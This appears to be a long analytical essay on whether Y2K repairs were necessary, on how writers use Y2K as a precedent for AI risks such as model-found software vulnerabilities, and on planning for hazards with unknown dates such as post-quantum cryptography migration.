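The index greatly narrows the gaps between some countries. The United States spent 340 times as much as Venezuela in total, but only about five times as much per telephone line. The ratio between the United States and Italy falls from nearly 14 to 2. Across all 50 countries, however, the index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a factor of about 160. The Center's claim that the real differences were much smaller than they appeared is therefore true of some pairs of countries but not others.

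The Center attributed part of the remaining difference to complexity. A country with more connections between its systems has more work to do on each system. The Center used the number of telephones per thousand people, which ranged from 19 in India to 679 in Sweden, as a rough measure of complexity. It found that countries with more telephones per person had generally spent more per telephone.

However, this check uses telephones twice, and countries with many telephones differ from others in more than their computers. Programmers earned far more in Sweden than in Bulgaria, so the same repair would have added more to the Swedish index. Telephone lines are also a crude proxy, because a household line counts as much as one that connects a bank's computers, although only the bank has software to repair.

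Counting only 1999 spending also seems to make early and late starters look more alike than they were. The US Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K over the whole period, or about $580 for each of the same 172 million lines. If Italy, as a late starter, had spent nearly all its money in 1999, the American figure would be six times the Italian one instead of double. This is a rough check because the totals come from different estimators and nobody seems to have published a full Italian total.

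The index also contains no information about outcomes. It can support the claim that countries with more technology spent more, but it cannot show whether an extra $100 per line prevented any failures. That would require comparing each country's spending with a comparable count of its failures, and no such count exists because reporting was so uneven.

### Dates that came early

Some systems had to handle dates after 1999 before the year 2000 arrived, and they provide evidence that does not depend on national statistics. The Gartner forecast that Quiggin used predicted that about a third of all failures would occur in 1999, but few of the failures that did occur that year were serious. According to Thomas, library cards and security passes with expiry dates after 1999 had been causing problems since earlier in the decade, and people corrected the faults as they appeared.

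These failures confirm that the fault was real and that staff could usually cope with it. But they happened one at a time, so they could not show what would happen if thousands of systems failed in the same week. They also came mostly from software that processes future dates, such as booking and card systems. A factory controller that reads only the current date gives no such early warning.

GPS counts weeks from January 1980 with a counter that holds only 1,024 values, and on the night of 21 August 1999 the counter returned to zero. The Senate Special Committee compares the event to a similar limit that some UNIX systems will reach in 2038, but does not say how many GPS receivers failed. Even a complete count of failures would show little about Y2K. The GPS fault lay in one type of counter with a published limit, whereas programmers had scattered two-digit years through millions of programs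 in ways that nobody had written down.

Another feared date was 9 September 1999, because 9/9/99 looked like a code that programmers used as a marker. The State Department used the day to rehearse its worldwide reporting system for the rollover, and every post that was due to report did so. The exercise tested only the reporting, and most programs would have stored the date as 090999, which does not match that code.

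### Three computers left unrepaired

The direct way to settle the dispute was to leave some systems unfixed and watch them. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* reports that one American state did this with three of its computers, and all three shut down when they reached 1 January 2000.

The article does not name the state or say what the three computers did, how the state had chosen them, or how long it took to restart them. If the state had chosen them at random, the result would suggest that well over a third of its unrepaired computers would have stopped. If the share were only 37 per cent, the chance of all three stopping would be 0.37³, or about 5 per cent. But a state that wanted to demonstrate the danger would probably have chosen computers in which it had already found the fault. In that case the result shows only that some known faults stopped computers, which the clock-forward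 tests had already shown.

Los Angeles County examined thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 per cent of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped without repairs, leaving it unable to pay its staff or benefit claimants. Koskinen repeated the figure in the State Department interview. The county examined far more than three machines, but it was reporting what it expected to happen, and it had already paid for the repairs.

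### Shared protection and the preparedness paradox

A fair comparison would need a country that repaired nothing and gained nothing from repairs elsewhere, and no such country existed. Suppose a thousand power companies use control systems from the same seven manufacturers. One company tests its system in 1997, finds a fault and reports it, and the manufacturer writes a correction. The other companies that use this product then only have to install the correction. One that starts in November 1999 may finish in a week, but it would have no correction to install if all thousand companies had waited.

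The same problem arises in vaccine studies, where an unvaccinated child may stay healthy because the other children in the school are vaccinated. Critics of the worldwide spending need to know what would have happened if everyone had done less, but Italy's experience can only help show what would have happened if Italy alone had done less.

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention tends to make the danger look imaginary afterwards. Koskinen described it in January 2000, without using the name, when he called it ironic that people questioned the problem because others had worked so consistently to solve it. The paradox is a good reason not to treat a quiet January as proof that the repairs were unnecessary, but it isn't evidence that they were necessary, because January would also have been quiet if the danger had been imaginary.

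A quiet outcome can prove little about how serious a danger was, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Y2K was a grave danger or a slight one. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet January was 99 per cent if the danger was slight, and 90 per cent if it was grave but people made thorough repairs. After a quiet January, the probability that the danger was grave is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent, only slightly below the initial 50 per cent.

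If the danger was grave, a country that repaired nothing and had no outside help might have had only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet January. A quiet January there would reduce the probability of a grave danger to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99), or about 17 per cent, and Quiggin would have clear evidence. But if foreign companies, patches and last-minute repairs raised that 20 per cent chance to 70, the probability of a grave danger would fall only to about 41 per cent. The strength of his evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how much protection the late starters had, and those in Italy and Russia had a good deal.

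### Critical systems, small firms and the total bill

The sample of countries and firms that did little includes no large financial systems. The International Y2K Cooperation Center observed that the organisations that depended most on computers started early because they could not risk waiting. Guenier knew of no organisation that had examined the problem and then decided to ignore it. The lack of serious disruption in Paraguay or in a small workshop therefore does not show what would have happened to a major bank without repairs. The evidence of frequent faults and long repair times still favours repairing such a bank's systems in advance.

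The comparison partly supports the critics on power, telephones and other infrastructure. Late starters kept these services running after a short, narrow search, so examining every chip was unnecessary once engineers knew which systems to check, but at first they did not know. Koskinen gives the example of airport runway lights, whose chips did not depend on the date although the system that controlled them did. A specialist from the Electric Power Research Institute told the January conference that even after years of tests, he and his colleagues had been fairly confident the grid would work but "were not sure."

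Small firms are the best evidence for fix on failure. Most had simple systems and could work by hand for a few days, and they were less likely than large firms to own a mainframe with old code. They could safely wait if suppliers had corrected the products they used and if a wrong result would not hurt anyone before somebody noticed it. A small medical laboratory would not meet the second condition, however few computers it owned.

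The total bill is harder to judge, partly because it may have been smaller than people usually say. Koskinen thought $200 billion was more realistic than the estimates of $300 billion to $600 billion. He reached that figure by doubling the Commerce Department's $100 billion for the United States, assuming the country accounted for about half of the world's spending. A reader objected under Quiggin's post that some of the spending had only brought upgrades forward, and that organisations had gained from checking what systems they owned. Quiggin agreed.

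The low bills of the late starters show what Y2K repairs cost once the tools existed and engineers knew where the faults were, so they are not evidence that the early starters could have spent as little. Somebody had to test lifts before anyone else could leave them alone, even though a year of those tests looks wasteful now that everyone knows the result.

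## Three lessons drawn from Y2K for AI

Nobody has settled the dispute over Y2K, but people who write about AI still cite it as a precedent. Some see proof that the world can act together against a technical danger. Others see an expensive scare that the alarm about AI repeats. Still others reject the comparison because the dangers of AI have no set date, no agreed fix and no end.

These writers also worry about different dangers. Some fear that AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment". Most of the 2026 discussion concerns the nearer danger that AI models may find vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers exploit) faster than people can repair them.

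### Y2K as a successful rehearsal

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* offers the most hopeful reading. It is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about advanced AI. The writer, who works on programming tools and software maintenance, had just watched Thomas's lecture and quotes it at length. The writer gives humanity "a solid F" for its coordination against COVID-19 in March 2020 but considers Y2K a success worth repeating, and hopes that preventing an AI catastrophe will go more like Y2K.

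The post considers several reasons why Y2K went better. One is that specialists may have been able to handle it alone, while a pandemic required something of everyone. But building owners had work to do as well. In June 1998 the construction company Bovis wrote to warn the owners of 870 buildings that ventilation, heating and intruder alarms might fail.

The writer is more confident in three other reasons. Y2K had no adversary, so after a bank sent its consultants home, no new version of the problem emerged to undo their work. It also had a definite end date, and people could change the date on a system to see what would happen without repairs.

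One commenter thought this cheap test must have been decisive. Another pointed to the timing. Companies had about three years, from 1997 to 1999, to budget for Y2K and hire people, and could repair each system at any time in that period. Governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to decide on measures that everyone then had to keep up indefinitely. The same commenter put acid rain and ozone depletion in the same class as Y2K, because companies could solve them with one-off investments spread over several years, and considered greenhouse gases a mixed case. Another reader doubted that the work on each system took only days or weeks, and cited the aircraft hangar that Deloitte rented for its General Motors project.

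The post is no stronger than Thomas's lecture as evidence about Y2K, and it repeats his unsupported claim of fifteen reactor shutdowns. Its conditions for success are more useful, but they give little reason for optimism about AI. Attackers adapt when defenders repair a flaw. Nobody can set a clock forward to see what next year's models will do, and each new model may require another round of spending. A reader who accepts the conditions could reasonably conclude that Y2K was an unusually easy case.

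Zachary Loeb also thinks people met the challenge of Y2K successfully, but he takes a different lesson from it. In *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), he recalls that a US federal standard from 1968 specified six-digit dates, with two digits for the year. The short format saved money at the time, and thirty years later even people who never used a computer depended on systems that followed the standard. He would therefore look less at doomsday scenarios and more at how companies are building AI into banking, telecommunications and other infrastructure. The lesson is to avoid creating a dependence that later needs repair, and it applies even if nobody can agree on how dangerous AI is.

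### AI alarm as another Y2K scare

Sceptics were comparing AI to Y2K before Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted much of the 2026 debate. Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) likened the excitement over ChatGPT to the "hysteria" of 1998 and 1999. Kenneth Smith's column *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026) makes the same comparison in its headline, although its subheading adds that the nation needs to modernise, "but safely". Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but argues that fear created a spending frenzy. He thinks corporations are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way.

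Briggs adds substance to the sceptics' case in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*. He complains that people who fear AI never settle on what they fear, and drop each specific reason as soon as someone challenges it. He also argues that people can simply unplug an AI system. This would cause delays, he says, but society has coped with outages in air traffic control, airlines and the SWIFT international payments system. His argument is close to Quiggin's case for fix on failure and shares its weakness, because both assume that people notice the failure in time and can reverse the harm.

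Other sceptics argue from many past alarms rather than a single precedent. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of famine. But a list of false alarms is a poor guide to the next alarm if it leaves out the warnings that came true. Because of the preparedness paradox, the list may also count dangers that people averted as false alarms.

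Better evidence for the sceptics comes from people who work in computer security, although none of them mentioned Y2K. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it warned that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. It invited selected companies to test their defences with the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

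Vicens reported for Reuters on 20 May that many practitioners thought early fears about Mythos were overstated. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was confirming which bugs were real, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking systems. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who works for the security firm Halcyon, said most threats still did not rely on AI at all.

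Security firms usually gain from alarm, so these doubts are more credible. But the same report contains reasons for concern. The researcher said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so less skilled people could use it. Nine days earlier, Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw for a planned mass attack. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the computing demands limiting access to Mythos to be resolved "pretty quickly".

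### The outages of November 2026

Events since May support the practitioners' diagnosis more than their reassurance. In October the security firm Wiz said it had used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the web. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* reports that developers quickly released a patch, but hacking attempts surged once the flaws were public. The Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland temporarily took several government websites offline.

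Then, from 12 November, a series of American computer systems failed. Microsoft's email stopped working, and the next day the aviation authority halted flights nationwide for four and a half hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages over the following days. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for the PHP flaw. He said that organisations were upgrading their systems and that some systems were "not coming back as expected".

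*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a similar explanation that a congressional official gave to the Washington Sun. According to the official, organisations were trying to install more patches at once than their systems could take.

The cause remains uncertain. Part of this explanation comes from anonymous sources, and the officials who gave it publicly were also trying to reassure people that nobody had attacked the country. The NSA publicly mentioned only routine maintenance, but the Washington Sun's sources said it had privately told members of Congress that AI had found the flaws that needed repair. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule one out.

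If Clayton is right, the main difficulty is fixing flaws without breaking systems, as the researcher Vicens interviewed had said six months earlier. In that case, a model that finds flaws quickly can cause disruption even if no attacker uses it, because defenders rush to install the patches. Some Y2K repairs also did damage, but organisations could spread them over years.

The outages are not evidence that AI has made hackers much more capable, which was the main fear the practitioners had disputed. The insurance firm Marsh reported that its clients had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, but the figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

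### AI as a problem without a midnight

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) called the situation "almost reminiscent of Y2K", except that cyber defences had already failed, before any deadline. It also observed that the governments best placed to improve security exploit vulnerabilities themselves for spying. No government had a reason to want the Y2K faults left in place.

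Two days later, the technology writer Anil Dash made the missing date central to *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026). He writes that organisations everywhere have to update their systems at once, as they did in the 1990s, but this time "we don't know what date the new millennium starts." He adds that nobody knows which systems have the fault. Companies in the 1990s did not know that either until they had made an inventory, but they at least knew what kind of fault to look for.

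Dash doubts that installing updates will be enough. He recommends asking whether a device needs to be online, or whether a task needs software at all. Disconnecting devices and removing unneeded software would reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet, so the value of these changes does not depend on predicting when an attack will come.

Jonathan Blessing, who coordinated the BBC's Y2K preparations in the Americas, argues in *Every Day is Y2K* that models like Mythos present "a condition" instead of a deadline with a fixed date like Y2K's. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Blessing expects each new model to find more flaws, so "there will be no midnight" to prepare for. He now writes for an advisory firm, which may benefit if clients expect a permanent crisis.

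Blank makes a similar point in *Anthropic Mythos* without using Y2K. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government hacking were a one-time event, so defenders were able to adapt over the following decade. He argues that Mythos changes what people can do, so the old response no longer fits.

These writers focus mainly on vulnerabilities, which can usually be repaired once someone writes a patch. The claim that AI has no agreed repair is stronger for alignment. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, the blogger Bryan (2026) notes that fixing two-digit years was tedious but programmers knew how to do it, whereas nobody has a comparable fix for alignment. He also points out that nobody wanted the Y2K bug, while millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful.

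OMB raised the lack of a deadline in 2000, before the debate over AI, when it objected to using Y2K as the model for computer security.

### How much depends on the verdict about Y2K

If the repairs prevented serious harm, Y2K was not a false alarm, and the comparison that Briggs and the Palo Alto Daily Post make undermines their own argument. If the repairs were mostly unnecessary, Y2K is a clear case of exaggeration, but the sceptics still need separate evidence that the dangers of AI are exaggerated too. Willies's argument depends less on whether the repairs were necessary, because he claims only that fear led to overspending, and even some defenders of the repairs accept that there was waste. The practitioners in the Reuters report make claims about what Mythos can do, and those claims do not depend on whether the Y2K repairs were necessary.

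The LessWrong post's argument also depends partly on whether Y2K remediation was necessary. The mobilisation shows that governments and companies can cooperate on dull technical work, even if the work was unnecessary. But it is an example of people averting a catastrophe only if a catastrophe was likely without it.

The argument from the missing date does not have this problem. Dash believes that the repairs protected the public, but someone who agrees with Quiggin could accept the same contrast, because the Y2K danger had a known date and a known kind of fault whether it was large or small. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, written in late 2023, columnist Peggy Noonan treats Y2K as unreal but still wants people to focus on AI as they once focused on the rollover. Her contrast is about whether the danger is real, not about its date, but it shows that someone can dismiss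 Y2K and still take AI risk seriously. The missing date limits what anyone can infer from Y2K, but does not show how dangerous AI is.

### Dates, tests and unfinished repairs

The LessWrong post lists a definite end among the reasons Y2K remediation succeeded, while Dash and Blessing want organisations to prepare without one. Bill Gates suspects that many people will not. In *Bill Gates is right about cyberattacks. That’s the scary part*, Poulos (2026) quotes a CBS News interview in which Gates said people might have to "suffer a few of the negatives" before they respond fully. He wanted concrete plans ready for that moment. On this view, a first serious incident would prompt people to act, as the calendar did for Y2K, which is acceptable only if people could recover from the incident.

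People also disagree about how much warning tests give. A clock-forward test showed an organisation how its own equipment would behave on a known day. Mythos's results showed that a model could find flaws, and governments treated them as a warning. But Evans doubted that performance under controlled conditions was a reliable guide to real attacks. Even an accurate test may come too late if the defence takes longer to build than the next group takes to develop a similar model.

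Finally, the writers disagree about whether anyone can complete the repair. The LessWrong writer describes Y2K as steady progress towards a world in which every system complied. Blessing thinks the question for vulnerabilities is whether people will find flaws faster than they can fix them, and he sees no reason to expect discovery to slow down. If serious flaws in existing software do run low, the work on vulnerabilities could come to resemble Y2K. Alignment would remain a separate problem, because researchers would still need a repair that works before they could ask how long it would take to finish.

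## Preparing for a hazard whose date is unknown

Y2K planners set their timetables by counting back from the rollover. If a hazard arrives on a known date *T* and the defence has a lead time *L*, work must start by *T* − *L*. A company that needed 36 months had to start by January 1997, and American auditors used the same method. If *T* is unknown, planners cannot calculate the latest start date.

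### Lead time and warning time

An organisation that does not know a hazard's date may decide to start preparing when it gets a credible warning. If the defence takes time *L* to prepare and the warning comes *W* before the hazard, the defence is ready in time only if *W* is at least as long as *L*. Otherwise, the organisation must have done *L* − *W* of the work before the warning. For example, if the defence takes 36 months and the warning comes 6 months ahead, the organisation must do 30 months of work before the warning, when nobody can show that the hazard is close.

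This assumes a steady pace. If emergency money doubled the pace after the warning, the team could do 12 months' work in the last 6 and would need to do only 24 beforehand. But other organisations would hear the same warning and look for the same specialists, as they did in the late 1990s. The team can wait for the warning to install finished repairs, but it cannot put off the inventory, because everything else depends on it. Early work also goes out of date. An inventory from three years ago omits everything the organisation has bought since.

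Planners rarely know exactly how long preparation will take or how much warning they will have. Many Y2K teams learned how long the work would take only by starting it, and the warning time for AI hazards depends largely on what capability tests show.

### The date as a probability

A planner who does not know the date may still estimate how likely the hazard is to arrive in a given year. In the simplest model, this rate is constant. If it is 20 per cent a year, the chance that the hazard has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.2*t*), so a defence that takes three years has a chance of e^(−0.6), or about 55 per cent, of being ready first. If work starts a year later, the chance falls to e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent.

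These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the arrival of any real hazard. The formula applies the rate continuously, so the chance of arrival within one year is about 18 per cent. If it were exactly 20 per cent in each separate year, the two results would be 51 and 41 per cent. Other assumptions change them much more:

| Assumed rate of arrival | Chance of finishing first, starting now | Starting in a year |
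|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, constant | 86% | 82% |
| 20% a year, constant | 55% | 45% |
| 40% a year, constant | 30% | 20% |
| Zero today, rising steadily by 10 percentage points a year | 64% | 45% |
| Zero for five years, then 20% a year | 100% | 100% |

If a hazard's date *T* is known and the defence takes time *L* to build, delay does no harm until *T* − *L*, after which the defence will be late. If the hazard instead has a constant rate of 20 per cent a year, there is no last safe day to start, and each year of delay cuts the remaining chance of finishing in time by about 18 per cent. The average wait is five years, and it is still five after three years in which the hazard has not occurred. A Y2K manager had less time in 1998 than in 1997, but under a constant rate the odds are the same every year, so they give an unpersuaded board no more reason to act than they did the year before.

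Waiting can still be sensible if the work gets cheaper over time, as Y2K repairs did. Suppose being caught unprepared would cost £100 million. At the constant 20 per cent rate, a year's delay lowers the chance of being ready by ten percentage points, which costs £10 million on average. Leaving interest aside, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the cost of the defence by more than £10 million.

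The table also assigns no value to a half-finished defence, which is usually too pessimistic. At the 20 per cent rate, a team that can protect the most important systems in the first year has an 82 per cent chance of finishing those in time. The order of the work therefore matters more when the date is unknown, whereas a Y2K team that expected to finish by December 1999 could repair its systems in almost any order.

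### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

Governments and companies are now preparing for a quantum computer powerful enough to break the public-key cryptography in common use. Nobody has announced such a machine or knows when one might arrive. Much of online security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network ("key establishment") and lets a recipient check who issued a message or software update ("digital signatures").

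In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which researchers believe will resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Organisations now have to find and replace whatever uses methods vulnerable to quantum computers. They can keep much of their other encryption. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the approved symmetric methods, in which both sides already share a key, are mostly thought strong enough.

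Preparing for Q-Day, the day a quantum computer can first break public-key encryption, resembles Y2K remediation in its inventories and its dependence on suppliers. Ivezic, whose consultancy advises on quantum security, compares the two at length in *Q-Day (Y2Q) vs. Y2K* and points out that no organisation can run one comprehensive test today to certify itself safe, as it could for Y2K by setting a clock forward. The owner of the first capable machine might also keep it secret, so everyone else might recognise Q-Day only in hindsight.

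Attackers do not have to wait for the machine before they start. They can copy encrypted data now and read it later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must therefore change their encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if the data has to stay secret for a long time. The security vendor Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives his rule as an inequality. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years the migration will take, and *Z* the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The organisation has a problem if

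*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and a machine that can break its current encryption will exist in 12 years. Since 10 + 7 is greater than 12, it is already too late to protect everything. A record sent in year 7, right before the migration ends, must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who copied it can read it in year 12. Every record sent between year 2 and year 7 is exposed for part of the time it should be secret. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the migration in 2 years.

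If data does not need to stay secret after the day it is used, *X* is close to zero and the rule only compares lead time with the time left. A system that only has to verify today's software updates would be ready five years before the machine. Y2K had no equivalent of *X*. A company that repaired its payroll in December 1999 was as safe at the rollover as one that had finished in 1997. An organisation that changes its encryption late, however, cannot retrieve the copies that attackers already hold.

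The inequality uses a single number for *Z*, although nobody knows its value. At an illustrative rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance that no capable machine appears is about 70 per cent over the hospital's 7 years of migration, but only about 43 per cent over the 17 years that full secrecy requires. The inequality also assumes that somebody has copied the data and can decrypt it as soon as the machine works. Phil Stupak, a former official in the White House's cyber office, says in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that early machines will probably be slow at breaking encryption, so the practical threat might come years after Q-Day.

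### Shifting estimates of the date

Utimaco quotes Mosca as estimating in April 2015 that there was a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. Nobody had publicly broken such encryption with a quantum computer by October 2026. That was by far the more likely outcome on Mosca's figures, so it is little evidence against them.

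His two odds imply a rate that rises from a little over 1 per cent a year before 2026 to about 11 per cent a year between 2026 and 2031. Someone who accepted them in 2015 and has since learned only that no machine has appeared would now put the chance of one by 2031 at (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or about 42 per cent.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts think someone will build a capable quantum computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Estimates vary widely, and some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years. Technology companies have recently named earlier dates. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that Microsoft expects to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it had originally projected. Microsoft has an interest in sounding optimistic about its own hardware,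 and a scalable machine may still be too small to break encryption.

GAO says the date is uncertain because nobody knows how fast the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, will grow, or how many an attack will need. Estimates of the number needed have fallen sharply. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*, citing a May 2026 report by Project Eleven, puts the number needed to attack a common form of encryption at 20 million in 2021, under 500,000 in a Google estimate of March 2026, and about 10,000 in another estimate from the same month. These figures are second-hand, and the lowest assumes a different type of machine, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Even so, a newly published method of attack can immediately bring the expected date forward by years without making the migration any faster.

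### The 2035 target and the earlier dates of 2026

The US government has set its own dates for dealing with the quantum risk, although no one knows when the threat will arrive. In May 2022 a national security memorandum told agencies to remove as much of the risk as was feasible by 2035. NIST had not yet finished its post-quantum cryptography standards, so agencies had a target before they had anything approved to install.

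President Trump moved part of the work to an earlier date in June 2026. His order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", whose failure or exposure would do the most damage. Two days later, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) added other systems with highly sensitive data and gave every agency 120 days to submit a plan. Neither document sets these dates for national security systems, which have separate rules.

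NIST (2026) announced its final timetable on 27 October. The report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), identifies the vulnerable methods and the standards that should replace them. NIST kept 2035 as the end of the transition. It will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. Owners may keep using a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, but NIST's standards prohibit the use of a disallowed one (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

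| Date | What US civilian agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Submit a migration plan |
| 31 December 2030 | Use post-quantum key establishment in priority systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Use post-quantum digital signatures in priority systems |
| After 2030 | Accept the risk if they keep using vulnerable methods elsewhere |
| 2035 | Complete the migration of the remaining systems |

Other governments have chosen similar dates. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK, while Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029. The EU wants critical infrastructure to complete the change by 2030. The G7's cyber expert group published a roadmap for banks in January 2026, which is listed in GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives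 by Country and Region*.

NIST says earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full integration into working systems. A transition of that length starting in August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 target is near the early end of that range, and the priority systems have only six or seven years, less than the earlier transitions took. The process that produced the standards began in 2016, so the full lead time to working protection could be 18 to 28 years.

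### What agencies had done by 2025

GAO examined the preparations of 24 major agencies between February 2024 and September 2025 and published its findings in October 2026. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* breaks them down:

| Task | Fully done | Partly or minimally done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of vulnerable systems, in order of priority | 1 | 22 | 1 |
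| Estimate of the money needed | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Testing | 0 | 1 | 23 |

Only one agency had begun work on testing, and it had just looked at which suppliers' products it might test. Eighteen agencies said they lacked expertise in cryptography and in compiling such inventories. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, says that 23 agencies had no documented process for keeping the inventory up to date, and that officials at 15 thought it was too early for automated tools or were waiting for another agency to recommend some. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that one department had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified network.

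Agencies were also slow to complete their Y2K inventories. In August 1997, with 28 months left, half of the 24 major agencies had finished assessing their systems. In September 2025, only one of 24 had a complete inventory of its vulnerable encryption, but the first deadline for priority systems was 63 months away. The agencies in 2025 were not necessarily further behind if replacing encryption takes about as long as Y2K repairs did, but NIST's experience of past transitions suggests that it takes much longer.

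The audit gives little information about progress in 2026 because GAO finished its work before the June order, and the public version does not show whether agencies have since corrected the problems. Meanwhile, Apple, Amazon's cloud business AWS, IBM and Meta have begun to build the new methods into their products, according to Coker. Agencies that buy these products may get some of the protection without running their own projects, as many late starters did before 2000.

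Q-Day's unknown date is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the slow start on preparing for it, because most organisations also started late on Y2K, whose date everyone knew. IYQ's *What Y2K Can Teach Us About Q-Day* (2025), an article from a sponsor of the International Year of Quantum, cites analysts who put Q-Day anywhere from 3 to 15 years away, and argues that this uncertainty makes it hard for executives to commit money now. It adds that many of them associate the word "quantum" with science fiction.

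### An official date in place of a natural one

An official deadline can allow much of the same planning that the rollover did. OMB works backwards from dates it set itself. Agencies plan and take inventory until 2027, run pilots until 2028, then migrate priority systems by the end of 2030. Each agency must name someone responsible for the work, and auditors can again identify who is late. Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, praised the order for "forcing ownership, prioritization, and timelines".

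OMB's early deadlines also helped during Y2K, but everyone knew the rollover would come whatever OMB decided. No event is due in January 2031 that would expose an agency that has failed to migrate.

An official date can also move. The June order advanced the deadline for priority systems by about four to five years, and a later president could postpone it just as easily. The order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Stupak told FedScoop that Congress must fund the work "or it's not going to happen". OMB's general objective is to reduce as much risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030, so an agency that falls short can argue that it did what was feasible. With Y2K, an unrepaired payroll system could fail on 1 January 2000 even if its owner had done everything feasible.

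The lack of a visible failure is probably the greater weakness. If an agency misses the 2030 deadline, its websites will load and its staff will log in as usual the next morning. Agencies reported their own Y2K readiness, and the rollover then roughly tested those reports. A false or careless claim to have replaced vulnerable encryption could go undetected for years. Someone therefore has to check such claims independently, which requires funding for more audits like GAO's.

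A deadline has more force if missing it immediately costs somebody money, as with the fines Visa threatened in the 1990s. Purchasing rules can have the same effect. From 2027, all new commercial products for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*. A supplier that is not ready then loses sales immediately, whether or not a quantum computer exists. The June order calls for a similar rule requiring federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

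A deadline may be too late even if everyone meets it. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called 2031 "too late. Way too late." Stupak doubted that agencies could realistically go faster. Both may be right, since Dunkin was talking about the danger and Stupak about the agencies' capacity. For example, an agency that must keep its data secret for ten years might change its encryption on time, at the end of 2030. If a machine that can break the old encryption appears at the end of 2035, whatever attackers copied from 2026 through 2030 will become readable too soon. An official deadline can mislead managers who take it as a forecast that nothing will happen before then.

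Governments could set similar dates for some defences against AI hazards. For example, they could require hospitals to be able to work without their networks by a certain year, even though nobody knows when an attacker with a capable model will strike. The method suits defences that engineers already know how to build. NIST could name a year for post-quantum encryption because there were standards to install, but there is no equivalent standard for alignment.

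### Measures worth taking whatever the date

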